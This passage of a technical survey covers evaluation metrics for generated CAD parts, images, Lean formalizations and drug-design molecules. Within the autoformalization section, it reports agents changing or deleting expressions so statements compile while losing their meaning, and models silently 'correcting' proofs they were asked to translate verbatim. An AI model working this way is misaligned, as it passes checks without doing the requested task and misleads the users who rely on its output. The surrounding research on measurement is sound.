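so a stress twice the reference's counts as much as one half the reference's. In one generated part, the parameter for the flange's radius also controlled the base and the circle of bolt holes. The part passed simulation without a solver error at every setting, but at the smallest radius its stress was 3.43 megapascals against 1.15 for the reference, a δ of 1.09. Across all models, 593 of 1,726 comparisons (34%) passed. Most of the failures were about evenly divided between parts that the software could not prepare for simulation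 and parts that broke an engineering limit or responded differently from the reference.

These checks take more work to build because someone has to decide which features matter and express each one as a measurement. The benchmark's materials and loads are also assumptions, so a pass means that the part responds like the reference in that test, but does not certify the part for use.

### Scoring a picture against its prompt

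When there is no reference, the cheapest method is embedding similarity. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. If u is the image's vector and v the text's, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity between two CLIP embeddings can range from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. SigLIP 2, a newer family of encoders from Google, supports the same comparison. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption for an image from a batch, whereas the SigLIP method trains a model to decide separately whether each image and caption match.

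CLIP's vectors capture a picture's topic better than the arrangement of its parts. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse, because it treats a caption much like a bag of words. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens, so the end of a long prompt may have no effect on the score.

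Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore, the measure that the BrickWright experiments used:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{caption}'? Please answer yes or no.").

Because the vision model processes the words and the picture together, it can distinguish who is eating what. Winoground tests this ability with 400 puzzles, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A metric solves a puzzle if it gives the right caption the higher score for each image and the right image the higher score for each caption. Lin and colleagues report that people solve 85.5% of the puzzles and CLIP 7.8%, which is below the 16.7% expected from guessing. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that VQAScore solved 75.5% with a recent vision model, Qwen3.5-27B. However, a single probability doesn't show which part of the prompt the image fails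 to match, and it can miss a small error in a long caption.

Question-based methods check each part of the prompt separately. *TIFA* (2023) generates multiple-choice questions from the prompt and scores the picture by the share that a vision model answers correctly. BrickBench bases its dependent yes/no questions on the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG). For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", DSG's questions would cover the presence, number and colour of the bicycles, the presence, number and material of the cows, and whether the bicycles are in front of the cows. Without the dependencies, a vision model shown a picture with no cows might still answer that the cows are plastic.

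Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, replace each yes or no with the probability of the right answer, a method called Soft-TIFA. How they average the probabilities determines what the score means. Suppose a picture gets 0.99 on six of those seven questions and 0.05 on the number of bicycles. The arithmetic mean, 0.86, reflects how much of the prompt is right. The geometric mean, 0.65, falls sharply when any one answer is wrong, so it tracks whether the whole prompt is right. These can differ widely in practice, as when human annotators found that one system, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the individual elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

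Question graphs depend on good questions. Lin and colleagues found that, for a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, DSG generated questions such as "is the someone happy?", which could refer to either person.

Negation causes a more systematic failure. For "a clown without a balloon", a natural question is whether there is a balloon. The right answer is no, but DSG and Soft-TIFA expect yes to every question, so they penalize a correct picture. Ramos and colleagues instead have the model answer each question twice, from the picture and from the caption alone. If pᵥ and pₜ are the two probabilities of yes, and the rest of the probability goes to no, the question's score is

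a = pᵥpₜ + (1 − pᵥ)(1 − pₜ).

For a picture without a balloon, pᵥ might be 0.05 and pₜ 0.02. A method that scores only the probability of yes gives the picture 0.05, while the agreement rule gives it 0.93. DEPICT weights questions by how clearly the caption answers them, then averages the result with VQAScore. The same model gives both answers, so if it makes the same mistake in both, the answers still agree.

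### How well the scores agree with people

Ramos and colleagues compared these four methods on GenAI-Bench, which has 9,600 pictures that people rated for how well they match their prompts. They ran each method on the same vision model and reported rank correlations, where 1 means a method orders the pictures exactly as people do and 0 means no relationship.

| Skill in the prompt | DSG | Soft-TIFA | VQAScore | DEPICT |
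|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Spatial relations | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Counting | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Comparison | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Negation | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Published results for CLIP on the full benchmark give a correlation of only 0.17. Every method agrees with people less on counts than on attributes, and the scores for which "yes" is the expected answer barely correlate with people's judgments on negation. DEPICT has the highest correlation in every row, but its developers ran the comparison. They also pooled pictures from all the prompts, so a method could get some of its correlation by recognizing easy prompts, even if it can't tell a good picture from a bad one for the same prompt.

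Kamath and colleagues reached a different ranking. On their benchmark, GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scored a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. The prompts probably account for much of the disagreement. GenEval 2's prompts and Soft-TIFA's questions come from the same templates of objects, attributes, counts and relations, with no negation, while GenAI-Bench uses freer prompts from designers. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 human annotations and likewise found that a metric could do better in one setting and worse in another.

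Newer methods are not always better. Saxon and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that TIFA and DSG did not significantly outperform CLIP on a hard set of real image-generator mistakes. The vision models behind such methods have since improved. Replacing the 2024 model in VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-4B raised its correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.55 to 0.63, with no change to the method.

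Some prompts remain difficult for automatic metrics to score. *KnowVis* (2026) tested pictures that required world knowledge. On prompts about formal science, CLIP's rank correlation with human judgments was −0.12 and VQAScore's was 0.04, so neither was useful. *JoLT* (2026), a paper on high-resolution image generation, compared nine text-alignment metrics and found strong agreement only between variants of the same method. The paper relies on a user study for its main claims about fidelity.

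A low correlation may also reflect disagreement among people. *CulturalFrames* (2025) tests pictures against cultural expectations. The best metric had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of prompt alignment, but the raters' correlation with one another was only 0.38.

A metric's agreement with human judgment can decline as generators change. The original GenEval benchmark relied on CLIP and an object detector trained on ordinary photographs. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human annotations and found that GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgment for two early Stable Diffusion models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval reported 75.4%, while people judged 93.1% of the pictures correct. The newer model's pictures looked less like the detector's training photographs. The 17.7-point error is far larger than the gains of two or three points that papers often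 report. VQAScore was also less reliable on generators released after its vision model, although the effect was smaller for Soft-TIFA.

### Correcting an imperfect automatic rater

A score can rank systems correctly and still give the wrong success rates. Many benchmarks run a classifier over every output and report the share it accepts. In *Do NOT Classify and Count* (EACL 2026), Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues measured the error this causes. They asked three language models to write 10,000 short stories each, with a given title and a positive, neutral or negative tone. They ran three classifiers on every story, and two researchers labelled 100 stories from each model.

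The researchers judged that 80 of 100 stories from Llama-2-7B had the right tone. The classifiers accepted 64%, 72% and 74% of all its stories. With 10,000 stories, chance moves each of those percentages by only about half a point, yet the classifiers differ by up to ten points. The human figure has a standard error of four points, which could explain the gap between the researchers and the best classifier, GPT-5, but probably not the gap between them and the worst.

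The bias has a simple form. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of successes that the classifier accepts (its true-positive rate) and f the share of failures that it accepts (its false-positive rate). The share it accepts overall is

q = tp + f(1 − p),

which rearranges to

p = (q − f)/(t − f).

Suppose the classifier accepts 85% of correct outputs (t = 0.85) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.10). If it accepts 70% of a generator's outputs, the corrected success rate is (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or 80%. The same classifier would overstate the success rate of a weak generator. If only 5% of that generator's outputs were correct, the classifier would accept 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 14%. The measured gap between the two generators would then be 56 points, although the true gap is 75.

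The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of t and f, which come from the human sample. If 80 of 100 labelled outputs are successes, only 20 failures remain for estimating f. Two wrong acceptances among those 20 give an estimate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If f is 30% rather than 10%, the corrected success rate in the example falls from 80% to 73%.

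In the study's own counts for Llama-2-7B, applying the formula raises the classifiers' figures from 64%, 72% and 74% to 92%, 82% and 84%. All three move in the right direction but still span about ten points. Saaro and colleagues therefore treat p, t and f as unknown quantities. The human labels give each a range of likely values, and the classifier's count narrows those ranges to combinations that could have produced that count. The resulting estimate is close to the human one, with a margin of error that reflects the remaining uncertainty.

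GPT-5's 9,900 additional ratings added only as much information as 87 to 104 human labels, depending on the generator. In a simulation with 500 human labels instead of 100, the additional ratings were equivalent to about 480 human labels, because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of GPT-5's error rates.

Each generator needs its own calibration. In a second experiment, on pictures meant to show a specified number of animals, one detector wrongly accepted 10 of 39 faulty pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only 1 of 95 from Stable Cascade. Uncorrected counts can also reverse the ranking of two models. By the weakest story classifier's counts, Llama-2-7B was almost certainly better than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, whereas the human labels gave the larger model an 85% chance of being better. Calibrating the classifier put that chance at 74%.

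The tasks in this study were simple, and the method assumes that the human labels are right. It also estimates one success rate for all conditions, although neutral stories seemed harder to write than the others. A benchmark with several kinds of question may need a separate sample for each, since a rater that judges colours well can still judge counts badly.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure starts with the error that would make an output useless. A benchmark builder can introduce only that error into several good outputs and compare the drop in score with the drop from a harmless change. Chamfer distance and IoU fail this test for the plate, because the extra millimetre worsens the score more than the missing hole does. For pictures, the error might be an extra bicycle, two objects in swapped positions, or a balloon that the prompt ruled out. If the score barely changes, the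 benchmark needs a direct check for that error, even if the score agrees well with human judgments on average.

Published figures for a measure's agreement with human raters are useful only if the test behind them resembles the benchmark. The test should have used similar prompts and recent generators, and should report how well the raters agreed with one another. What raters are asked also matters. In their study of GenEval, Kamath and colleagues asked raters separately whether a picture matched its prompt and whether it was well made, so that raters would not mark down a faithful picture for clumsy drawing. Where no such test exists, people can label a random sample of about 100 outputs from each generator. These labels can show whether the measure detects the errors that matter and provide the rates needed to correct it.

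## Mathematical statements that compile but say something else

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. The target is an informal theorem, and the output is a Lean statement. Validity is exact because Lean's compiler either accepts or rejects the statement. The compiler looks up every name and checks that the types fit together, for example that a function defined on numbers is not given a set. It has no access to the informal theorem, so it cannot detect a statement with the wrong meaning.

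Many systems translate only the statement and put Lean's placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go. They draw on Mathlib, a large library of Lean definitions and theorems. Such a translation is faithful if the Lean statement makes the same claim as the informal one. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) makes the test for whether the two statements mean the same thing a separate part of its definition, and notes that this test is hard to specify because informal language is ambiguous.

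### Three versions of one theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the problem with the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. All three of these versions compile:

| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Status |
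|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | K is compact and not empty; f is continuous on K | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | True |
| Missing assumption | K is compact; f is continuous on K | The same | False when K is empty |
| Swapped quantifiers | K is compact and not empty; f is continuous on K | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, but trivial |

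The empty set is compact but has no point at which a function could reach a maximum, so the version without the assumption that the set is nonempty is false. It is also the more literal translation, because the English sentence omits that assumption too. Mathematicians take it for granted, so a faithful translation has to add it.

In the faithful version, a single x must do at least as well as every y. Swapping the quantifiers lets x depend on y, so choosing x = y proves the statement. That proof doesn't use compactness or continuity, just as the response is irrelevant when a chip design satisfies its specification vacuously.

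Requiring a proof as well as successful compilation would reject the version with the missing assumption, but the trivial version would still pass.

### University mathematics in *Beyond Compilation*

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often statements that compile have the wrong meaning. They took 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The textbooks contain no Lean versions, and a theorem can have several correct translations, so they used two judges from different model families, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade each translation from 0 to 10. A translation is accepted if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9.

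The eight systems include two general models, three models trained to formalize statements and two trained to prove theorems. The eighth is an agent that runs GPT-5.2 with first drafts from the Herald model, a search tool for Mathlib and the web, and error messages from Lean. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Compiles | Accepted | Gap, in points | Share of compiling statements rejected |
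|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 34% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 63% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 70% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 53% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 58% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 5% |

The two Kimina models and StepFun-Formalizer attempted only 217 of the statements. The agent has the widest gap between statements that compile and statements the judges accept, partly because it compiles the most. Kimina-Prover's gap is much narrower, but the judges rejected more than half of its compiling statements, compared with a third of the agent's.

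To test the judges, three human reviewers graded how another system, Aristotle, translated 60 randomly chosen statements. One translation was missing. On the other 59, the reviewers' majority verdict matched the automatic one in 54 cases (91.5%, with a 95% interval from 82% to 96%). The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections. Six of the 13 had been rejected automatically because they didn't compile. The reviewers confirmed four of the other seven, which the judges had rejected.

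A larger audit of the agent's translations found errors in the same direction. One expert confirmed 67 of 70 sampled acceptances. A panel of three reviewed all 67 rejections and confirmed 54, so at least 23.8 of the agent's 29.5 points are real translation errors. If the expert's rate holds for all 131 acceptances, adding the 13 wrongly rejected translations gives about 138 faithful ones, or 61% of the benchmark instead of 57.7%.

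One error that the panel confirmed shows how hard these mistakes can be to spot. The textbook says that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses, "i.e., a matrix group", contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks almost the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a square matrix as zero when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption but does not contain the identity. Gemini graded this translation 10 and GPT-5.2 graded it 6, while the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

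### When error messages from Lean change the meaning

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with every combination of its tools. On average, access to Lean's error messages raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points and the acceptance rate by 27.2. The other 22.1 points, nearly half of the compilation gain, came from statements that compiled but failed the judges' test. The judges were probably wrong about some of these. If four in five were real errors, as in the audit of the full agent, about 18 of the 49 points were mistranslations.

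The agent's design may contribute to this. A run ends as soon as the statement compiles in Lean, and although the agent is prompted to check the meaning, no program enforces that check. The agent can clear an error message by removing or changing the expression that caused it, even if the theorem needs that expression. When the agent had error messages but no drafting tool, adding search cut the number of compiling statements that the judges rejected from 76 to 57, while the number they accepted rose from 127 to 132.

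*LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs, provides direct evidence of such repairs. Experts judged that it handled 2% of correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 18% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). A common cause was a small slip, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. The faulty step could not compile, so the repair loop corrected it despite being instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

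### Better translators, the same judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to two models newer than those in the table, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. The models' compile rates were 94.3% and 96.0%, and GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements from each, leaving gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points. The researchers then had two models review the 54 rejections, first Claude Opus 5.5, which could run checks in Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol. This review found only 4 translation errors. It attributed 32 of the other rejections to the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements and 7 to both.

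This review is imperfect because Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations and, in a trial, the procedure missed about one in six of the errors people had found. Stronger evidence comes from ten pairs of translations in which GPT-5.2 accepted one model's version and rejected the other's. Lean proved the two versions equivalent in nine of these pairs. In one pair, the versions were identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 had graded one 10 and the other 2.

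As translators improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are correct. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 compiling statements are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them along with 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them along with 99 faithful ones, so only 8% are correct. A benchmark that keeps the same judge as translators improve can therefore report a gap between compiling and faithful statements that is mostly the judge's mistakes.

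### Graduate mathematics in *MathAtlas*

More advanced mathematics is harder to translate, partly because Mathlib lacks many of the concepts. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, exercises and examples from 103 graduate textbooks. Its main score is the share of translations that compile and that a judge model rates as faithful.

The best system for statements, ReForm 8B, was correct on 9.8%, and the best for definitions, gpt-oss-120b, was correct on 16.7%. Ranking by compile rate would have put Kimina 7B first on statements. Its output compiled for 27.3% of them, compared with 19.0% for ReForm, but was correct for only 2.3%.

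On about 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites, the best score was 2.6%. When a concept is missing from Mathlib, the system has to define it first, and a wrong or placeholder definition can make a statement wrong even if the rest of it looks right. The best system got 27.9% of definitions right when Mathlib had a match and 16.8% when it didn't. All the systems tested were open models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these scores don't show what current systems can do.

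The scores also depend on the judge, a specialized model called CriticLean 32B. To test judges on this material, Patel and colleagues built MA-Align, a set of 200 compiling translations, each labeled as faithful or unfaithful. CriticLean agreed with the labels on 80% of definitions and 75% of statements, compared with 83% and 86% on two earlier test sets of easier mathematics. A smaller version agreed on 56% of statements, little better than guessing. GPT-5.2, with a prompt tuned on examples from the benchmark, agreed on 86% of definitions and 80% of statements, but the researchers considered it too expensive for the main experiments. These figures do not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, so readers cannot use them to correct the benchmark's scores.

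### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a benchmark has a trusted Lean version of each theorem, a program can compare a translation with that version and prove its result. BEq+, a method from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), tries to prove that the translation and the trusted version imply each other.

This test has a logical flaw, because any two proven theorems imply each other. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean has proofs of both, so a prover can assume one, ignore it and prove the other directly. By the same reasoning, the faithful and trivial versions of the extreme value theorem are equivalent. BEq+ restricts its search and so misses some of these proofs, but it still accepted 94% to 96% of the equivalent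 but unrelated pairs that Yu and colleagues chose. A stronger prover would find more such proofs.

Yu and colleagues instead compare assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions. This separates the two versions of the extreme value theorem, because only the trivial conclusion holds without the assumptions. Their program accepted none of the unrelated pairs and none of a set of statements with small changes of meaning. LeanScorer, a model judge, accepted 42% of the statements with small changes. However, Yu and colleagues' program also rejects some harmless rewordings, such as replacing a < b with a + 1 < b + 1.

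Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, allow a proof to use only certain kinds of steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from Mathlib. On 1,303 labelled pairs, their method accepted no wrong pairs and found 65.6% of the equivalent ones, typically taking two seconds on a laptop. BEq+ found 61.8%, but 4.2% of the pairs it accepted were wrong. These results use labels that Li and colleagues revised. With the published labels, their method found 51.4% of the equivalent pairs.

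They also had a language model write the proofs. With two of the four prompts, it proved both directions for about 40% of the pairs that were not equivalent. A program that checked every step rejected all of those proofs and still confirmed 81.1% of 407 equivalent pairs, up from 65.4% for the search alone. A better prover can therefore help, as long as a separate program checks its proofs.

Every method of this kind needs a reference, and the reference may be wrong. A translation that repeats the mistake passes, and one that avoids it may fail. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 problems, and others that were easier than the original problems.

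### Back-translation and testing consequences

Back-translation can check a Lean statement without a reference formalization. One model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original, and another compares the result with the original English statement. The judge in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) first checks whether the back-translation implies the original, and then whether the original implies the back-translation. If both hold, the Lean statement gets the top score. If only the first holds, the Lean statement is stronger than the original, which is acceptable under the rubric.

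Back-translation should expose the swapped quantifiers in the extreme value theorem, but it could easily miss the matrix error, because the natural English for Mathlib's matrix operation is "inverse", which hides the difference. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also translates the English back into the formal language and compares the two formal statements. A mismatch can come from any of the three translations, so a model has to work out which one caused it.

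Mohammad and Sheikh compared several methods on a benchmark of about 2,100 statements, more than half of which they had altered by fixed rules, such as dropping an assumption. They allowed each method to raise false alarms on about 3% of the faithful statements.

| Method | Altered statements detected | Cost relative to compiling |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 11.4% | 1× |
| Proving the statement | 41.2% | 18× |
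| Back-translation | 58.9% | 4× |
| Model judge | 63.3% | 2× |
| Testing consequences | 89.6% | 26× |

The last row shows their own method, which generates claims that should and should not follow from the theorem and uses Lean to test them against the translation. For example, if the translation drops the word "closed" from a theorem about closed intervals, the function 1/x on the open interval (0, 1) is a counterexample. Choosing the tests adaptively reduces the compute to 8× with almost no loss of accuracy. The method may do worse on the errors models actually make, which are less regular than rule-based edits.

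In one of the paper's own examples, the method labeled an unfaithful translation as faithful. The original theorem is that a homomorphism of groups is injective if only the identity maps to the identity. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as one of convention, but the version for monoids is false. Adding two natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1, so it is not injective.

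### Human review

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* describes review by people who know Lean and its library as the most reliable way to check whether a translation is faithful. Such people are scarce, and they sometimes disagree. In the Aristotle audit, pairs of reviewers reached the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the translations. Across the audits in *Beyond Compilation*, at least three translations accepted by a majority of reviewers were later shown in Lean to be unfaithful.

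*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements from research mathematics, requires human review of every contribution, but its maintainers have still had to fix 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. They also run automated provers on the collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. This would also work for the extreme value theorem, where a disproof would reveal the missing assumption and a one-line proof would raise suspicion about the trivial version.

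Some disputes arise because the original statement is unclear. An AI system's first proof of Erdős Problem 728 settled one reading of the question, but according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was uncertain whether Erdős had meant that reading. Checking against the original wording could not have resolved this uncertainty.

### What a proof of the wrong statement is worth

Proving the Lean translation of a theorem establishes the original only if the translation implies it. A translation stronger than the original is therefore still useful. A proof of a trivial version of the extreme value theorem establishes nothing about maxima, although Lean checks it as strictly as any other proof.

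A false statement can do more harm. The version that omits the assumption can't be proved, but a project might store it with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and build on it. Applying it to the empty set gives a point in a set that has none, and any statement follows from that contradiction. Lean can list the theorems that depend on "sorry", but users have to request the list.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find the first wrong step in a written proof. It counts a Lean proof as evidence only if the translated step passes a faithfulness test. With GPT-5.4, the system gave the right answer for 81.4% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of the faithfulness test.

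Even when the statement is right, a Lean proof may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem about a polynomial and a proof that factored it incorrectly, then asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof with the right factors. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made small changes to written proofs, such as altering a number, and found that seven models often restored the original content instead of translating the change.

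Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. The main Lean theorem uses the statement from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so the theorem itself is proved. The written estimate still needs a separate check because the Lean proof confirms only the weaker version.

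## Testing whether the output depends on the target

BrickGPT's score of 2.4% on BrickBench did not show whether the model used its prompts. A high fidelity score may not show this either, because some outputs score well against almost any target, and a generator that produces them can have a good average without using the target at all. To test whether the output depends on the target, a benchmark builder has to score the same output against other targets, or other outputs against the same target.

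Most of the evidence comes from structure-based drug design. A generator receives the three-dimensional shape of a protein pocket, a hollow where a small molecule can bind, and designs a molecule for it. A docking program then places the molecule in the pocket and estimates the binding energy in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Lower energies mean stronger predicted binding, but the tables below reverse the sign so higher scores are better.

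### The swap test

The swap test scores every output against every target. With n targets, this fills an n × n matrix in which Sᵢⱼ is the score of the output for target i against target j. The diagonal holds the ordinary fidelity scores, and the test compares them with the rest:

D = (average of Sᵢᵢ) − (average of Sᵢⱼ where i ≠ j).

Suppose one generator returns the same generic molecule for three pockets, and another designs a different molecule for each. Their docking scores might be:

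| Molecule | Pocket 1 | Pocket 2 | Pocket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, returned for all three pockets | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Designed for pocket 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Designed for pocket 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Designed for pocket 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The generic generator's matrix repeats the same row three times. Both generators have 6, 8 and 10 on the diagonal, so their ordinary fidelity scores are identical. Off the diagonal, the generic generator averages 8 and the generator that designs for each pocket averages 7, so D is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

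The test works because each score has three parts:

Sᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ + mᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢ is how well output i scores against targets in general, bⱼ is how high scores against target j tend to be, and mᵢⱼ is how well output i matches target j. Each output and each target has the same weight on the diagonal as off it, so a and b cancel in D, leaving only m.

A permutation test shows whether D could be due to chance. A program randomly reassigns the outputs to the targets many times and recalculates the diagonal average each time. If the outputs don't depend on the target, the true assignment is no better than a random one. With three targets there are only six possible assignments, so even a perfect result has a one-in-six probability of occurring by chance. With ten targets there are more than 3.6 million. If the generator makes several outputs per target, the program should reassign them as a group.

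Retrieval accuracy, computed from the same matrix, is the share of outputs that score highest against their intended target. A blind generator would average 1/n. Pocket 3 in the example yields high scores for any molecule, so every molecule scores highest there. Accuracy is therefore one in three for both generators, although one of them designs for each pocket.

Subtracting each pocket's average score for ordinary molecules corrects the problem by putting the pockets on a common scale. If those averages are 5, 7 and 9 in the three pockets, each designed molecule then scores 1 in its own pocket and 0 in the others, and retrieval becomes perfect. The generic molecule scores 1 in every pocket, so retrieval is no better than chance.

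A generator can have low retrieval accuracy even when its output depends on the target. The scoring method may be too weak to detect a match, or the generator may give each target the answer meant for its neighbour. Training a classifier to predict the target from the output would detect the second kind of dependence.

### Shuffled targets and target-blind baselines

Another test is to run the generator again with the wrong target and score the new output against the original target. If the target is the generator's only input, the average result should match the average off-diagonal score in the swap test. This test is more informative when the generator has other inputs, because a builder can shuffle one input and keep the rest fixed.

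Molecule generators often receive information about the target through a separate input, the number of atoms. *DBMol* (Qin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a method for designing molecules for a given pocket, sets this number to match a known ligand, a molecule that binds to the target. *Rethinking Specificity in SBDD* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) bases it on the size of the pocket. Larger molecules tend to get better docking scores, a weakness that *Generative Flows on Synthetic Pathway for Drug Design* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) counters by also rewarding drug-likeness. A network that learned only the size of a pocket could therefore still gain some fidelity. Shuffling the pocket while keeping the number of atoms would show whether the generator uses anything more.

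A simpler check is to compare the outputs for two different targets while keeping the random seed fixed. If the outputs are identical, the difference between the targets had no effect. Different outputs are weaker evidence that the generator follows the target, since the changes may be unrelated to what the target specifies.

A target-blind baseline is a generator that never sees the target, such as one that draws random molecules from the training set. Its fidelity score shows how much of a system's score requires no knowledge of the target. The fairest baseline has the same architecture, training data, filters and number of attempts as the system under test. The number of attempts matters because choosing the best of 100 outputs for a target uses information about the target, even if the generator never saw it.

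The baseline also shows whether the scoring method can detect use of the target. Qin and colleagues tested several generators on seven proteins, with 100 molecules per protein from each, and included DeFoG, which receives no information about the protein. They scored the molecules with AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, two models that predict how a protein and a molecule fit together:

| Generator | Sees the pocket | AlphaFold 3 success | Boltz-2 success |
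|---|---|---|---|
| DeFoG | No | 89% | 13% |
| CGFlow-ZS | Yes | 92% | 32% |
| DiffSBDD | Yes | 94% | 44% |
| DBMol | Yes | 92% | 47% |

DeFoG, a generator that receives no information about the protein, scores nearly as well as the pocket-aware generators on the AlphaFold 3 measure. The Boltz-2 measure, which requires strong predicted binding and a preference for the right pocket, clearly separates DeFoG from the others. DBMol's 47% on this measure is not independent evidence, because the method uses Boltz-2 to improve its molecules, but the other two pocket-aware generators also score well above DeFoG. Without DeFoG for comparison, an AlphaFold 3 success rate of 92% would look like strong evidence of design for a specific pocket.

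### Molecules that score well in many pockets

By 2023, pocket-based generators regularly produced molecules with better docking scores than known ligands. *Delta Score* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared four of these generators with random molecules from ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds. The random molecules beat the known ligand on 22.4% of targets, and a trained model called Shape2mol did so on 26.5%.

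Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and with random molecules from the training set. They used CrossDocked2020, a dataset of proteins with their ligands, and the docking program Glide. The random molecules scored better than the reference ligand 30.83% of the time, about as often as molecules from AR (30.55%), a model that builds molecules atom by atom. Molecules from the best model, DecompDiff, did so 56.04% of the time.

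For each of 20 pockets, they also took the best-scoring of 100 generated molecules and docked it in every pocket in the test set. Only 2 of the 20 molecules scored best in the pocket they were generated for. One molecule that Ren and colleagues examined scored about −10.1 in its own pocket and averaged −7.0 across the test set. Known ligands averaged only −6.4 in the pockets they bind.

Gao and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a molecule x and a pocket y,

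p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x).

Gao and colleagues treat a docking score as an estimate of the energy E(x, y) of molecule x and pocket y, and assume that p(x, y) is proportional to exp(−E(x, y)). A generator can then increase p(x, y) by finding molecules that prefer this pocket, which increases p(y | x), or molecules that bind well in general, which increases p(x). Gao and colleagues argue that newer generators had mostly found the second kind.

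Their formula for the preference is

log p(y | x) = −E(x, y) − log Σ exp(−E(x, y′)),

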